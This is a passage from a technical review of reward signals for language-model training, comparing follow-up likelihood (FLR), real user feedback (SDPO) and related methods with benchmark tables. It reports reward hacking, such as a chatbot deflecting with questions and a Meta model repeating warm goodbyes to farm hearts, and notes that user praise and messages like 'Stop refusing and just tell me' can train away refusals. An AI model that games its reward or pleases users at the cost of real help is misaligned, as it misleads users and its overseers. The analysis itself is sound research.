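In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) make a closer comparison, between an explicit reward model and a DPO model that were both built on Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt in their benchmark calls for a style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers, and only one of four replies fits. The explicit model had a pairwise accuracy of 62.7% and the DPO model 55.4%. At picking the best of the four replies, where chance is 25%, the explicit model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%.

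The endogenous reward, which uses no preference labels, had a pairwise accuracy of 61.3% on the same benchmark. It used a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the comparison with the DPO model is loose. But the result makes sense for this task because a reply in the requested style is more probable after the prompt, so likelihood already measures most of what the benchmark tests.

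## Does follow-up likelihood work as a reward model?

Follow-up likelihood would be a much easier reward to build than an implicit reward if a chatbot could learn from it, because it requires only a short list of remarks instead of preference pairs. Researchers tried something similar four years before FED.

### Penalising replies that draw a dull answer

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot on rewards they had designed by hand. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, calls this the first use of reinforcement learning in a fully end-to-end system for conversational replies. The researchers listed eight dull answers, such as "I have no idea", and penalised any reply that was likely to draw one:

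$$r_1(y) = -\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{|s|} \log p(s \mid y)$$

Here $S$ is the list of dull answers and $|s|$ is the number of tokens in answer $s$. The probabilities come from a network trained on film subtitles. FULL's formula is nearly the same, but it uses complaints instead of dull answers and also takes the earlier conversation into account.

This term made up a quarter of the total reward. Another quarter penalised a speaker for saying much the same thing twice in a row. The remaining half rewarded coherence, measured as the reply's average log-likelihood plus the average log-likelihood of the previous line given the reply. Li and colleagues included the coherence term because an ungrammatical or incoherent reply might otherwise earn a high reward, so it partly served the purpose that a KL penalty serves today.

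The chatbot was trained through conversations of up to five turns with a copy of itself. Crowd workers then compared it with its starting system, which was trained to choose replies by their mutual information with the context. Three workers judged each of 500 single replies and 200 simulated conversations.

| Question to the judges | New system better | Old system better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
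| Which reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Individual replies were hardly better, but whole conversations were much better. The old system's conversations often got stuck, for instance with both speakers repeating "See you later."

The new system tended to end its turns with a question. When asked its age, it said it was 16 and asked why the other speaker wanted to know. That reply is easy to answer, so it suits the reward. When asked for its full name, it replied "What's yours?", which is just as easy to answer but is no use to the person asking.

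Nobody ran the training without the dull-answer term, so its share of the improvement is unknown. Simulated conversations also became longer, averaging 4.5 turns instead of 3.4, but this is weak evidence because the researchers counted a conversation as over once a speaker gave one of eight dull answers, which is close to what the training penalised. They concluded that no hand-made reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that rewards should ideally come from people.

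### From sixty remarks to a preference pair

In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, Chen Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to modern assistants and called the method "follow-up likelihood as reward" (FLR). A model trained to follow instructions, either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2-7B-Instruct, stands in for the user.

They divided helpfulness into three qualities: understanding, engagingness and instruction-following. For each one they wrote ten positive and ten negative remarks. The score for quality $t$ is

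$$s_t(x,y) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \log p(f_i^{+} \mid x, y) - \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \log p(f_j^{-} \mid x, y)$$

and the FLR score is the average of the three.

To train a chatbot, they have it write several replies to the same prompt, and then they score each one. The highest-scoring reply becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. They leave out the replies in between because pairs with similar scores might confuse the training, and they drop a pair if its two scores are equal. DPO then uses only which reply scored higher, not the size of the difference.

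Suppose a user asks a model to explain quantum theory to a five-year-old. One candidate response compares it to a magical toy box, another gives a textbook definition, and a third asks what the child already knows. The table uses one pair of remarks per quality instead of ten, and its log-likelihoods are invented.

| Remark | Toy box | Textbook | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| That makes perfect sense! | −11 | −13 | −18 |
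| That makes no sense! | −15 | −14 | −19 |
| This is very interesting. | −12 | −14 | −19 |
| That's not very interesting. | −17 | −16 | −21 |
| You did a fantastic job following my instructions. | −24 | −29 | −33 |
| You didn't adhere to my instructions. | −26 | −25 | −32 |
| **FLR score** | **3.67** | **−0.33** | **0.67** |
| Score from the negative remarks only | 19.33 | 18.33 | 24.00 |

The toy box reply becomes the preferred one and the textbook reply the rejected one. The last row works like FULL and puts the question first, because a user who has just been asked a question will probably answer it instead of making any of these remarks.

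Bayes' theorem shows how FLR relates to the other likelihood scores. With one positive and one negative remark,

$$\log \frac{p(f^{+} \mid x, y)}{p(f^{-} \mid x, y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid x, f^{+})}{p(y \mid x, f^{-})} + \log \frac{p(f^{+} \mid x)}{p(f^{-} \mid x)}$$

where $p(y \mid x, f)$ is the probability of the reply given that remark $f$ comes next. The last term is the same for every reply to a given context. FLR is therefore a log-ratio of the reply's likelihoods, like the implicit reward, except that both come from the same model. One assumes a pleased user and the other a displeased one. The reply's general likelihood cancels.

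### Does FLR match trained reward models?

Zhang and colleagues write that FLR matches strong reward models trained on large sets of human or GPT-4 labels. The first and last columns of numbers below are their results, and the middle two are averages calculated from their results for each dataset. All FLR rows use Llama 3.

| Score | Accuracy, 8 datasets (%) | Without the hard chat pairs (%) | 4 largest datasets (%) | Correlation with ratings |
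|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply likelihood (Llama 3) | 56.3 | 58.0 | 51.9 | 0.11 |
| FLR | 66.4 | 66.9 | 57.1 | 0.43 |
| FLR, fine-tuned on feedback | 71.0 | 73.2 | 62.3 | 0.58 |
| PairRM | 65.5 | 67.7 | 58.0 | – |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 65.6 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 0.13 |
| Oasst-Pythia 6.9B | 66.0 | 70.0 | 61.9 | 0.32 |
| Starling 7B | 69.3 | 73.4 | 63.7 | 0.49 |
| Prometheus 7B | 70.5 | 73.7 | 62.0 | 0.46 |
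| ArmoRM 8B | 76.3 | 76.3 | 64.2 | 0.50 |

(ArmoRM's accuracies leave out HH-RLHF, which it was trained on.)

Across all eight datasets, FLR without fine-tuning narrowly beats PairRM, GPT-3.5 and Oasst, but it falls behind all three without one small dataset, the 456 hard chat pairs in RewardBench. Many of these pairs include a fluent answer to a slightly different question. FLR gets 63.2% of the 456 pairs right, while the other three get between 38% and 51%.

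On the four largest datasets, which contain 92% of the pairs, FLR scores 57.1%, lower than every trained model in the table. "Matches" therefore overstates how well the version without fine-tuning performs. The fine-tuned version does match Starling and Prometheus.

The gap to ArmoRM is slightly smaller than it looks, because ArmoRM's average leaves out HH-RLHF, a dataset that is hard for all the other methods. On the same seven datasets, FLR scores 67.5% and the fine-tuned version scores 72.2%.

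FLR does better on the MT-Bench ratings, where its correlation is 0.56 even without fine-tuning, compared with 0.49 for the best of the trained models. It also ranks 30 chatbots in almost the same order as Chatbot Arena's users do, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, the same as ArmoRM's. With Qwen2 as the scorer, that correlation drops to 0.59.

Prompting the same Llama model to judge which reply is better also requires no new labels, but it was less accurate than FLR on chat pairs. RewardBench reports that the prompted model scored 85.5% on the easy pairs and 41.6% on the hard ones. FLR scores 90.5% and 63.2% on the same pairs.

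### The missing starting model

The paper's main evidence that it is better to measure the likelihood of the next remark than that of the reply is FLR's ten-point lead over reply likelihood. This baseline is the log-probability of the reply under a DPO-trained model. Besides Llama 3, the researchers tried Qwen2, Tulu 2 and Zephyr, and the averages were all between 56% and 59%.

They don't mention subtracting the log-probability under the starting model, which would turn this score into the implicit reward. Judging by their numbers, they probably didn't subtract it. The table compares those numbers with the results that the benchmark's makers published for the same two models, with and without the subtraction.

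| Score | Easy chat pairs (%) | Hard chat pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, baseline in the FLR paper | 86.6 | 39.0 |
| Tulu 2 7B, no subtraction | 85.5 | 35.2 |
| Tulu 2 7B, implicit reward | 97.5 | 56.1 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha, baseline in the FLR paper | 80.2 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha, no subtraction | 80.7 | 52.0 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha, implicit reward | 91.6 | 62.5 |
| FLR (Llama 3) | 90.5 | 63.2 |

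With the subtraction, Zephyr does about as well as FLR on both sets of pairs. The subtraction added 6 to 14 points in Liu and colleagues' tests on RM-Bench, so it could easily close a ten-point gap.

A low score for raw likelihood is not surprising. *SimPO* (2024) cites a finding that even after a lot of training, models trained with DPO rank preference pairs at random by average log-likelihood. All four baselines also fall below 50% on SHP, a large preference dataset. If people there tend to prefer longer replies, this may be because summed log-likelihood penalizes long replies.

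The comparison shows that follow-up likelihood beats raw reply likelihood by a wide margin. It is less clear whether it beats the implicit reward, though it probably does on the older preference datasets, where implicit rewards have done little better than chance. The implicit reward also requires two models, one trained on preference pairs and the model it was trained from, while follow-up likelihood can use any single chat model.

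### Why complaints alone are not enough here

FULL uses five complaints and no compliments. Zhang and colleagues tested each half of their score separately, and neither half did well.

| Remarks used | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with ratings | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Correlation after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.4 | 0.43 | 71.0 | 0.58 |
| Negative only | 57.5 | −0.12 | 56.3 | −0.03 |
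| Positive only | 54.7 | 0.17 | 67.1 | 0.48 |

One way to explain this is to split the log-likelihood of a remark into two parts. Let $a$ measure how likely the user is to make any remark of this kind after the reply, and let $b$ measure how pleased the user would be. Leaving out constants,

$$\log p(f^{+} \mid x,y) = a + b, \qquad \log p(f^{-} \mid x,y) = a - b$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $2b$, so $a$ cancels. A score that uses only complaints equals $b - a$.

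In small talk, a good reply gives the user something specific to answer, so $a$ is low and the $-a$ in the score helps FULL.

In FLR's tests on requests for help, $a$ seems to work the other way. The complaints-only score correlates negatively with the ratings even though $b$ correlates positively, so $a$ must be higher for better replies. This is probably because a user with a complete answer has little left to do but comment on it, while a user with half an answer carries on with the task. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, the three correlations without fine-tuning imply that $a$ varies about 17 times as much as $b$. This is a very rough figure because the correlations are averages over four datasets, but it shows why the subtraction matters so much.

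On preference pairs, both halves are slightly better than chance. The two replies in a pair share a context, so the part of $a$ that depends on the context cancels, and the rest acts mostly as noise.

The choice of remarks may also matter. De Bruyn and colleagues kept the five complaints that agreed best with the ratings they tested on, while FLR uses all sixty remarks as written. Dropping the remarks for any one quality lowered FLR's accuracy by less than two points.

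After fine-tuning, the compliments alone do nearly as well as the full score, and the complaints add only about four points. This is the opposite of FULL's result, so complaints are not always more informative.

### Is it free of annotation?

The fine-tuning taught the scoring model to react as a user would. The training examples swap the usual roles, so the model sets the task, receives a reply and writes feedback on it. The feedback comes from 100,000 items in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 assessed replies from other models. GPT-3.5 rewrote each assessment in the first person so it would sound like a user's.

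The fine-tuned version doesn't use preference pairs, but it learns from 100,000 judgements of quality by a stronger model. The paper's comparison table lists these judgements as external annotations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such feedback could instead come from real conversations, though they didn't use any because that data is noisy and expensive to clean.

Even the version of FLR without fine-tuning depends indirectly on preference labels, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been trained on preference data with DPO. FLR adds no labels, but the experiments don't show whether it would work with a model that had never been trained on preferences.

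### Training a chatbot on FLR

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, using four signals to choose the pairs. They used the same prompts and training settings for each signal.

| Signal | Labels behind it | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length (%) | AlpacaEval, unadjusted (%) | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 28.7 | – | – | 20.6 |
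| FLR | 0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 2,078 | 22.2 |
| FLR, fine-tuned | 100,000 | 35.2 | 35.5 | 2,003 | 24.5 |
| PairRM | about 490,000 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 1,847 | 25.2 |
| ArmoRM | about 1 million | 41.4 | 39.1 | 1,904 | 28.4 |

With a different set of prompts, FLR reached 33.2% on AlpacaEval. On the shared prompts, it achieved about 30% of ArmoRM's gain, and the fine-tuned version about half. FLR's gain of 1.6 points on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error of about ±2 points.

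On FLASK, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 5, the average score fell from 3.76 to 3.72. On WildBench, the trained model beat the original in 57.6% of comparisons. The method seems to improve Llama 3 without new labels, but not by much.

It helped Qwen2-7B-Instruct less. The AlpacaEval score fell from 29.7% to 28.8% with DPO, and to 26.2% with KTO, a similar method that doesn't need pairs. The results on WildBench and FLASK improved a little. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a one-point drop means little, but Qwen2 shows no sign of Llama 3's gain. The researchers suggest that FLR is sensitive to how the scoring model was trained, and Qwen2 was the weaker scorer on the preference pairs (63.6% against 66.4%).

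Qwen2 rose to 34.3% when the fine-tuned Llama 3 scored its replies. In the earlier run, Qwen2 apparently scored its own replies, so part of the gain may come from using a better model as the scorer rather than from the feedback data.

All of these tests use language models as judges. Two of them, AlpacaEval and FLASK, use versions of GPT-4, which also supplied the feedback for the fine-tuned scorer. A policy that has learned to match GPT-4's preferences would score well on them even if people didn't notice any improvement.

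### Length and longer training

FLR produced the longest answers in the table. Adjusting for length lowers its AlpacaEval score by 1.6 points and raises ArmoRM's by 2.3, so FLR seems to reward length more than ArmoRM does. Some preference for length makes sense, because complete answers are often longer and users are more likely to comment on them. But the paper doesn't report how often the higher-scoring reply was the longer one. It also gives no length-adjusted result for WildBench, where FLR's gain looks clearest.

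The evidence is also limited because training lasted only one round. FLR scored only replies generated by the policy before training, so it was not tested on replies from a policy already optimised to raise its scores, which is when over-optimisation usually appears.

The formula for the best policy suggests what might happen. Take a single positive remark $f^{+}$, use $\log p(f^{+} \mid x, y)$ as the reward, and let the same model serve as scorer and starting policy. With a KL coefficient of β,

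$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\; p(f^{+} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

When β = 1, the right-hand side is the joint probability of the reply and the remark, so the best policy is $p(y \mid x, f^{+})$. The chatbot learns to say whatever usually comes before praise, which includes good answers but also goodbyes, because people often say thank you at the end of a conversation.

Suppose the starting model gives a useful answer 99% of the time and says a warm goodbye 1% of the time. Praise follows 2% of the answers and 20% of the goodbyes. Goodbyes rise to 9% of replies with β = 1, 50% with β = 0.5, and 99% with β = 0.25. Subtracting the likelihood of complaints wouldn't prevent this, since few people complain about a warm goodbye.

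Something similar happened at Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The model worked very well for comparing whole systems. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for about 10,000 steps on this reward combined with rewards for helpfulness and safety, using a KL penalty. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 on the heart reward increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. The larger weight also lowered the helpfulness score more. When they optimised for hearts too strongly, the chatbot started repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to end a conversation on a warm note, so the reward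 model had learned a real pattern, which the policy exploited.

More recently, an agent that practised with a simulated user also began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Some practice tasks required questions because the simulated user withheld information. The developers reduced the habit by adding penalties for needless questions and for asking instead of answering. This agent wasn't trained on follow-up likelihood, but the 2016 chatbot learned a similar habit from a reward close to follow-up likelihood.

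FLR's developers could test for both problems by running several more rounds of DPO and having people rate the replies after each one. Neither such a test nor an independent replication of FLR seems to have appeared.

Later work has mostly changed what the model has to predict. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues propose FLIP, which has a model guess the instruction from the reply and uses the similarity between the guess and the real instruction as the reward. Like FLR, it needs no reference. It should catch replies that answer the wrong question, but a false answer can fit the instruction as well as a true one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) still uses the next remark, but takes it from real users.

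## Can real users' next messages replace simulated ones?

A real follow-up can contain new information, unlike a simulated one, which contains only what the scoring model already predicts a user will write. For example, if a user runs a chatbot's program and pastes back the error message, the message shows that the program failed. FLR's sixty fixed remarks can't provide this kind of information.

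### Rewards from users' reactions

Researchers tried learning from real reactions well before FLR. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user message and reply. They computed rewards from the users' side of the conversation, including its sentiment, length and laughter, measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions.

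Without a KL penalty, the trained chatbot asked a question at every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing sentences like "where did you say to me?" Adding the penalty kept its English ordinary, and it still became more cheerful and polite.

They also trained chatbots on one reward at a time and had people rate five qualities, for a maximum total of 35. The chatbot trained on users' sentiment scored 15.4, and the one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0, probably because users seldom voted. The margins of error are about ±1.5, so the difference is only weak evidence that sentiment is the better signal. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, the trained chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions, but people didn't rate their quality any higher.

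In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) had far more data, with 3.1 million replies from the public version of BlenderBot. They trained classifiers to predict from a reply whether the user's next message would have some property, such as being long or joyful. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies and kept the one the classifier scored highest. Crowd workers judged the comparisons in the table's first column of numbers, which shows the new reply's share of wins minus its share of losses. GPT-3.5 labelled the other properties.

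| What the chosen reply maximises | Net wins over BlenderBot | Asks for information (%) | Controversial (%) | Unfriendly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (BlenderBot) | – | 32.5 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Reply likelihood | +3.0 | 43.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Chance of any answer | −1.0 | 47.5 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Chance of an answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Chance of a joyful answer of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

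Choosing replies that were likely to get any answer made the chatbot more controversial, perhaps because people tend to respond when provoked. Choosing for joy halved the controversial replies. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 replies per row. With so few replies, the drop to 8.5% is probably real, but the rise to 24.5% is borderline and the differences in unfriendliness could be chance. All these signals, including reply likelihood, led to more requests for information, much like the 2016 chatbot's habit of asking questions. Because they all had this effect, part of the increase may come from the way the system generated and reranked its candidates.

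### Rescoring a reply after the user has answered

These methods reduce a message to one property and discard the rest of its content. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), uses the whole message. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the reply and $o$ the user's next message. The model first computes the probability of each token of $y$ given $x$. Then the researchers add $o$ to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer, and the same model computes the probabilities of the same tokens again. It doesn't write a new reply. The training signal for token $i$ is the change in log-probability:

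$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the reply. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more probable when the message is absent, and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less probable. The model thus learns to do straight away what it would otherwise do only after a complaint.

In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?", the model replies "YES, water is wet.", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented.

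| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability after it | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.56 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| **Sum** | | | **−3.77** |

Most of the blame falls on the comma, where the reply should have ended. After the comma, "water is wet" is a natural continuation even with the complaint in the prompt. "YES" was right, and its probability rises slightly. A single score for the whole reply, such as FLR's, can't separate the good token from the bad ones. When training lowers the comma's probability, the probabilities of the other possible tokens at that position rise, including that of the marker that ends the reply.

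### The link to follow-up likelihood

The sum of the $A_i$ is the change in the log-probability of the whole reply. We can split the joint probability of the reply and the message in two ways:

$$p(y \mid x)\; p(o \mid x, y) = p(o \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, o)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log p(y \mid x, o) - \log p(y \mid x) = \log p(o \mid x, y) - \log p(o \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is follow-up likelihood, and the second is the same for every reply to a given context. SDPO therefore looks like follow-up likelihood with the user's real next message instead of a fixed list of follow-ups.

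But the identity gives the wrong sign when the user's next message is a complaint. Suppose the model answers "YES, water is wet." 60% of the time and "YES" 40% of the time, and the complaint follows 10% of the long replies and 0.1% of the short ones. A complaint then raises the probability that the reply was the long one from 60% to 99%. Both sides of the identity equal 0.50 for the long reply, so training on this signal would reinforce the reply that annoyed the user. FULL and FLR avoid the problem because their designers knew which remarks were complaints and subtracted their likelihood scores.

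SDPO avoids it because a prompted language model doesn't follow the identity, which holds only if all four probabilities come from one joint distribution. A model computes $p(o \mid x, y)$ by reading the conversation in order, but SDPO computes $\pi(y \mid x, o)$ from a prompt that presents the message as guidance, so the two may be inconsistent. For example, "I said YES or NO only" is evidence that the previous reply was too long, but as guidance it favours a short one. With praise, both readings favour the reply that the user liked. The identity is therefore a reasonable guide for praise but fails for complaints, which are much more common.

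The paper admits that a transformer doesn't literally condition in this way, but it assumes so in order to argue that SDPO maximises the user's hidden reward $r$. Averaged over the messages that might follow a reply, its result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

Here $Z$ depends on the reply, so it doesn't cancel when we compare replies. If one reply is worth five points more than another whatever the user says next, its $r$ and $\log Z$ are both five higher, and the signal is the same for both replies. Under the same assumptions, the left side is a KL divergence between the messages that follow this reply and the messages that follow replies in general. It is never negative, and it is large for any reply, including an insult, that draws an unusual reaction. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect SDPO to work,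 so the case for it has to rest on experiments.

### Results on 14,000 conversations

The researchers took their data from WildFeedback, which keeps the roughly 3% of conversations in WildChat that contain signs of feedback. WildChat is a collection of over a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Dropping the WildFeedback conversations with no follow-up left 14,000 conversations and about 50,000 follow-up messages. The replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the trained models learned from reactions to other models' replies.

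| Model | AlpacaEval | Instruction-following (IFEval) | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B, before DPO | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

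All four models improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but most of the changes are small. On AlpacaEval, only Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points is clearly larger than the noise, and that model got worse at the maths and coding tasks among the hard prompts. The models weren't simply imitating the logged replies, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on those replies cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Shuffling the messages between conversations would have been a useful control, because it would separate the effect of what users wrote from the effect of training with any extra message in the prompt.

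SDPO also adapted quickly to individual tastes. Trained with a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 messages. But Qwen3-8B both simulated that user and judged the comparisons.

### Who writes back?

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat. Excluding each conversation's opening request, about 55% of messages were new requests, 36% were further attempts with some feedback, 7% were further attempts without any, and 2% were praise. Every conversation also ends with a reply that the user didn't answer, and the log looks the same whether the user got what they wanted or gave up.

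People who give feedback are mostly unhappy. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from feedback alone but 83% after correction. If both figures are right, unhappy users were about nine times as likely as happy ones to leave feedback. The paper's own correction is a Bayesian model that estimates the quality of different groups of interactions together, so each group's estimate draws on the others.

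SDPO doesn't estimate average quality, so this error doesn't affect it directly. But it learns mostly from people who complain, and their tastes may be unusual. Long conversations also supply more messages than short ones, and after the fifth turn, 83% of WildChat messages are further attempts with feedback.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction for silent signals such as copying a reply. They assume that a user copies a reply only if they like it and also happen to be someone who would copy it. If the first has probability $s$ and the second $t$, and the two are independent, the probability that a user who copied nothing liked the reply is

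$$\frac{s(1-t)}{1 - st}$$

With $s = 0.8$, the probability that a user liked a reply they didn't copy is 78% if users copy 10% of the replies they like, but 29% if they copy 90%. So not copying is weak evidence of dislike in small talk, where people rarely copy anything, but strong evidence when the user asked for a paragraph to paste into a letter. The method trains one model to estimate $s$ and another to estimate $t$, and keeps the first as the reward model.

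On UltraFeedback, this reward model explained 52% of the variance in the true labels, compared with 15% for one that treated silence as dislike. However, the experiment simulated the copying by hiding labels from an existing dataset. Real logs would be harder to learn from because they reveal only the product $st$. If users copy 10% of some kind of reply, the logs don't show whether they like all of them and copy one in ten, or like one in ten and copy every one they like. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these probabilities are correct.

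### What is the message about?

Many follow-ups have little to do with the quality of the reply. When a user asks "What is 27*4?" after receiving a draft email, SDPO's signal is close to zero for every token, because the question doesn't change how the model would write the email. The paper illustrates this with a handful of cases. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on random WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, the AlpacaEval gain shrank from 2.6 to 1.4 points and the score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

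Even real feedback may apply to only one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that generalized wrongly from this would give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. In the paper's sample of critical feedback from real conversations, a language model classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

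*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) therefore splits each message into separate points and sorts them into three kinds. A Fix is a requirement that every valid answer must meet, such as a correct date. A Spec is a preference among valid answers, such as the vegan pasta. A Null gives no usable direction. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. By a stricter test, feedback was fully usable in 50% of the real tasks but in 97% of tasks with a simulated user. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably make learning from feedback look too easy.

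The method applies SDPO only to the Fix points, with a KL penalty. A second component uses the Spec points to learn when to revise a finished answer. The table gives average scores after training on feedback from a simulated user.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| SDPO on whole messages | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SDPO on Fix points, with the penalty | 51.9 | 51.4 |
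| Full method | 55.9 | 53.2 |

SDPO on whole messages gained almost nothing here, although the feedback was unusually clean. Training with the full method on real feedback raised Ministral's AlpacaEval score by 2.5 points, but its win rate against the logged replies rose by only 1.1 points on new requests from the same real-user dataset.

Researchers also dispute whether the content of feedback helps at all. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with the complaint in the prompt or from the original request alone. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the new replies. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised Vicuna 7B's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its score on the harder WildBench from 28.0 to 23.4. They suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what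 the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. The same thing may have happened to Qwen3-4B on the hard prompts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges instead. They had two models revise 1,000 real replies with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of revisions that resolved the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. But when only the revision with feedback resolved the complaint, a stronger Gemini judge preferred it in just 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's, with ties counted as failures.

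If judges miss such improvements, AlpacaEval may understate what SDPO achieves. But the evidence from real conversations is weak, because the automatic check of whether a complaint was resolved agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). The automatic check was much more reliable for errors that the researchers had planted (0.81). With those errors, the judge preferred the corrected reply in 55% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 81% of Qwen's, so judges still seem to miss improvements, but less often.

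### Pleasing a user and helping one

A real user can be pleased with a bad answer, such as wrong directions to the station. Real messages have an advantage over simulated ones only when the user has had a chance to try the answer, for example by running a program and seeing it crash.

Users can also be pleased for bad reasons. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose replies drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. Among those they read, they saw users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. Some of the praise was part of an attempt to talk the model into harmful tasks. Training Vicuna to favour replies that drew praise and avoid those that drew complaints barely changed its MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. The heart reactions at Meta had a similar flaw, since they rewarded warm goodbyes.

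SDPO has no built-in defence against this. If a user writes "Stop refusing and just tell me", the message makes a refusal less probable, and training carries that over to later conversations. The researchers suggest adding principles to the prompt that tell the model how to interpret feedback, but they haven't tested this.

Jin and colleagues have their model rewrite a reply using the user's feedback, and they keep the pair for DPO only if a reward model scores the rewrite at least as high as the original. The reward model also receives a summary of the user's earlier conversations, because users' preferences differ. Of 5,000 WildChat users, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers that a beginner could follow. Jin and colleagues found that filtering for quality was essential. But their filter relies on Athene-RM-8B, an existing trained reward model, so the users' messages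 supplement a reward model rather than replace it.

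## Can the likelihood of a human-written reply serve as a reward?

A model can learn from the millions of human replies in records of ordinary conversation without any ratings. Supervised training already does this by raising the log-probability of each human reply, $\log p(g \mid x)$. This log-probability doesn't depend on the chatbot's own reply, so it can't serve as a reward for that reply, but it can serve as a reward for what the model writes beforehand.

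Many recent language models write out reasoning $z$ before they answer. During training, the model reads the context $x$ and writes its reasoning. A program then puts the human reply $g$ where the model's own reply would go and computes $\log p(g \mid x, z)$. Reasoning that makes the human reply more probable gets a higher reward. For example, someone might say that their cat ran away but they still hope she'll come back. Reasoning that the speaker wants encouragement makes "I hope she does" more probable than reasoning about cat food does.

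### Rewarding the reasoning

The ideal objective would be the log-probability of the human reply averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. Nobody can compute that average exactly, because there are too many possible texts, so researchers maximise a lower bound instead:

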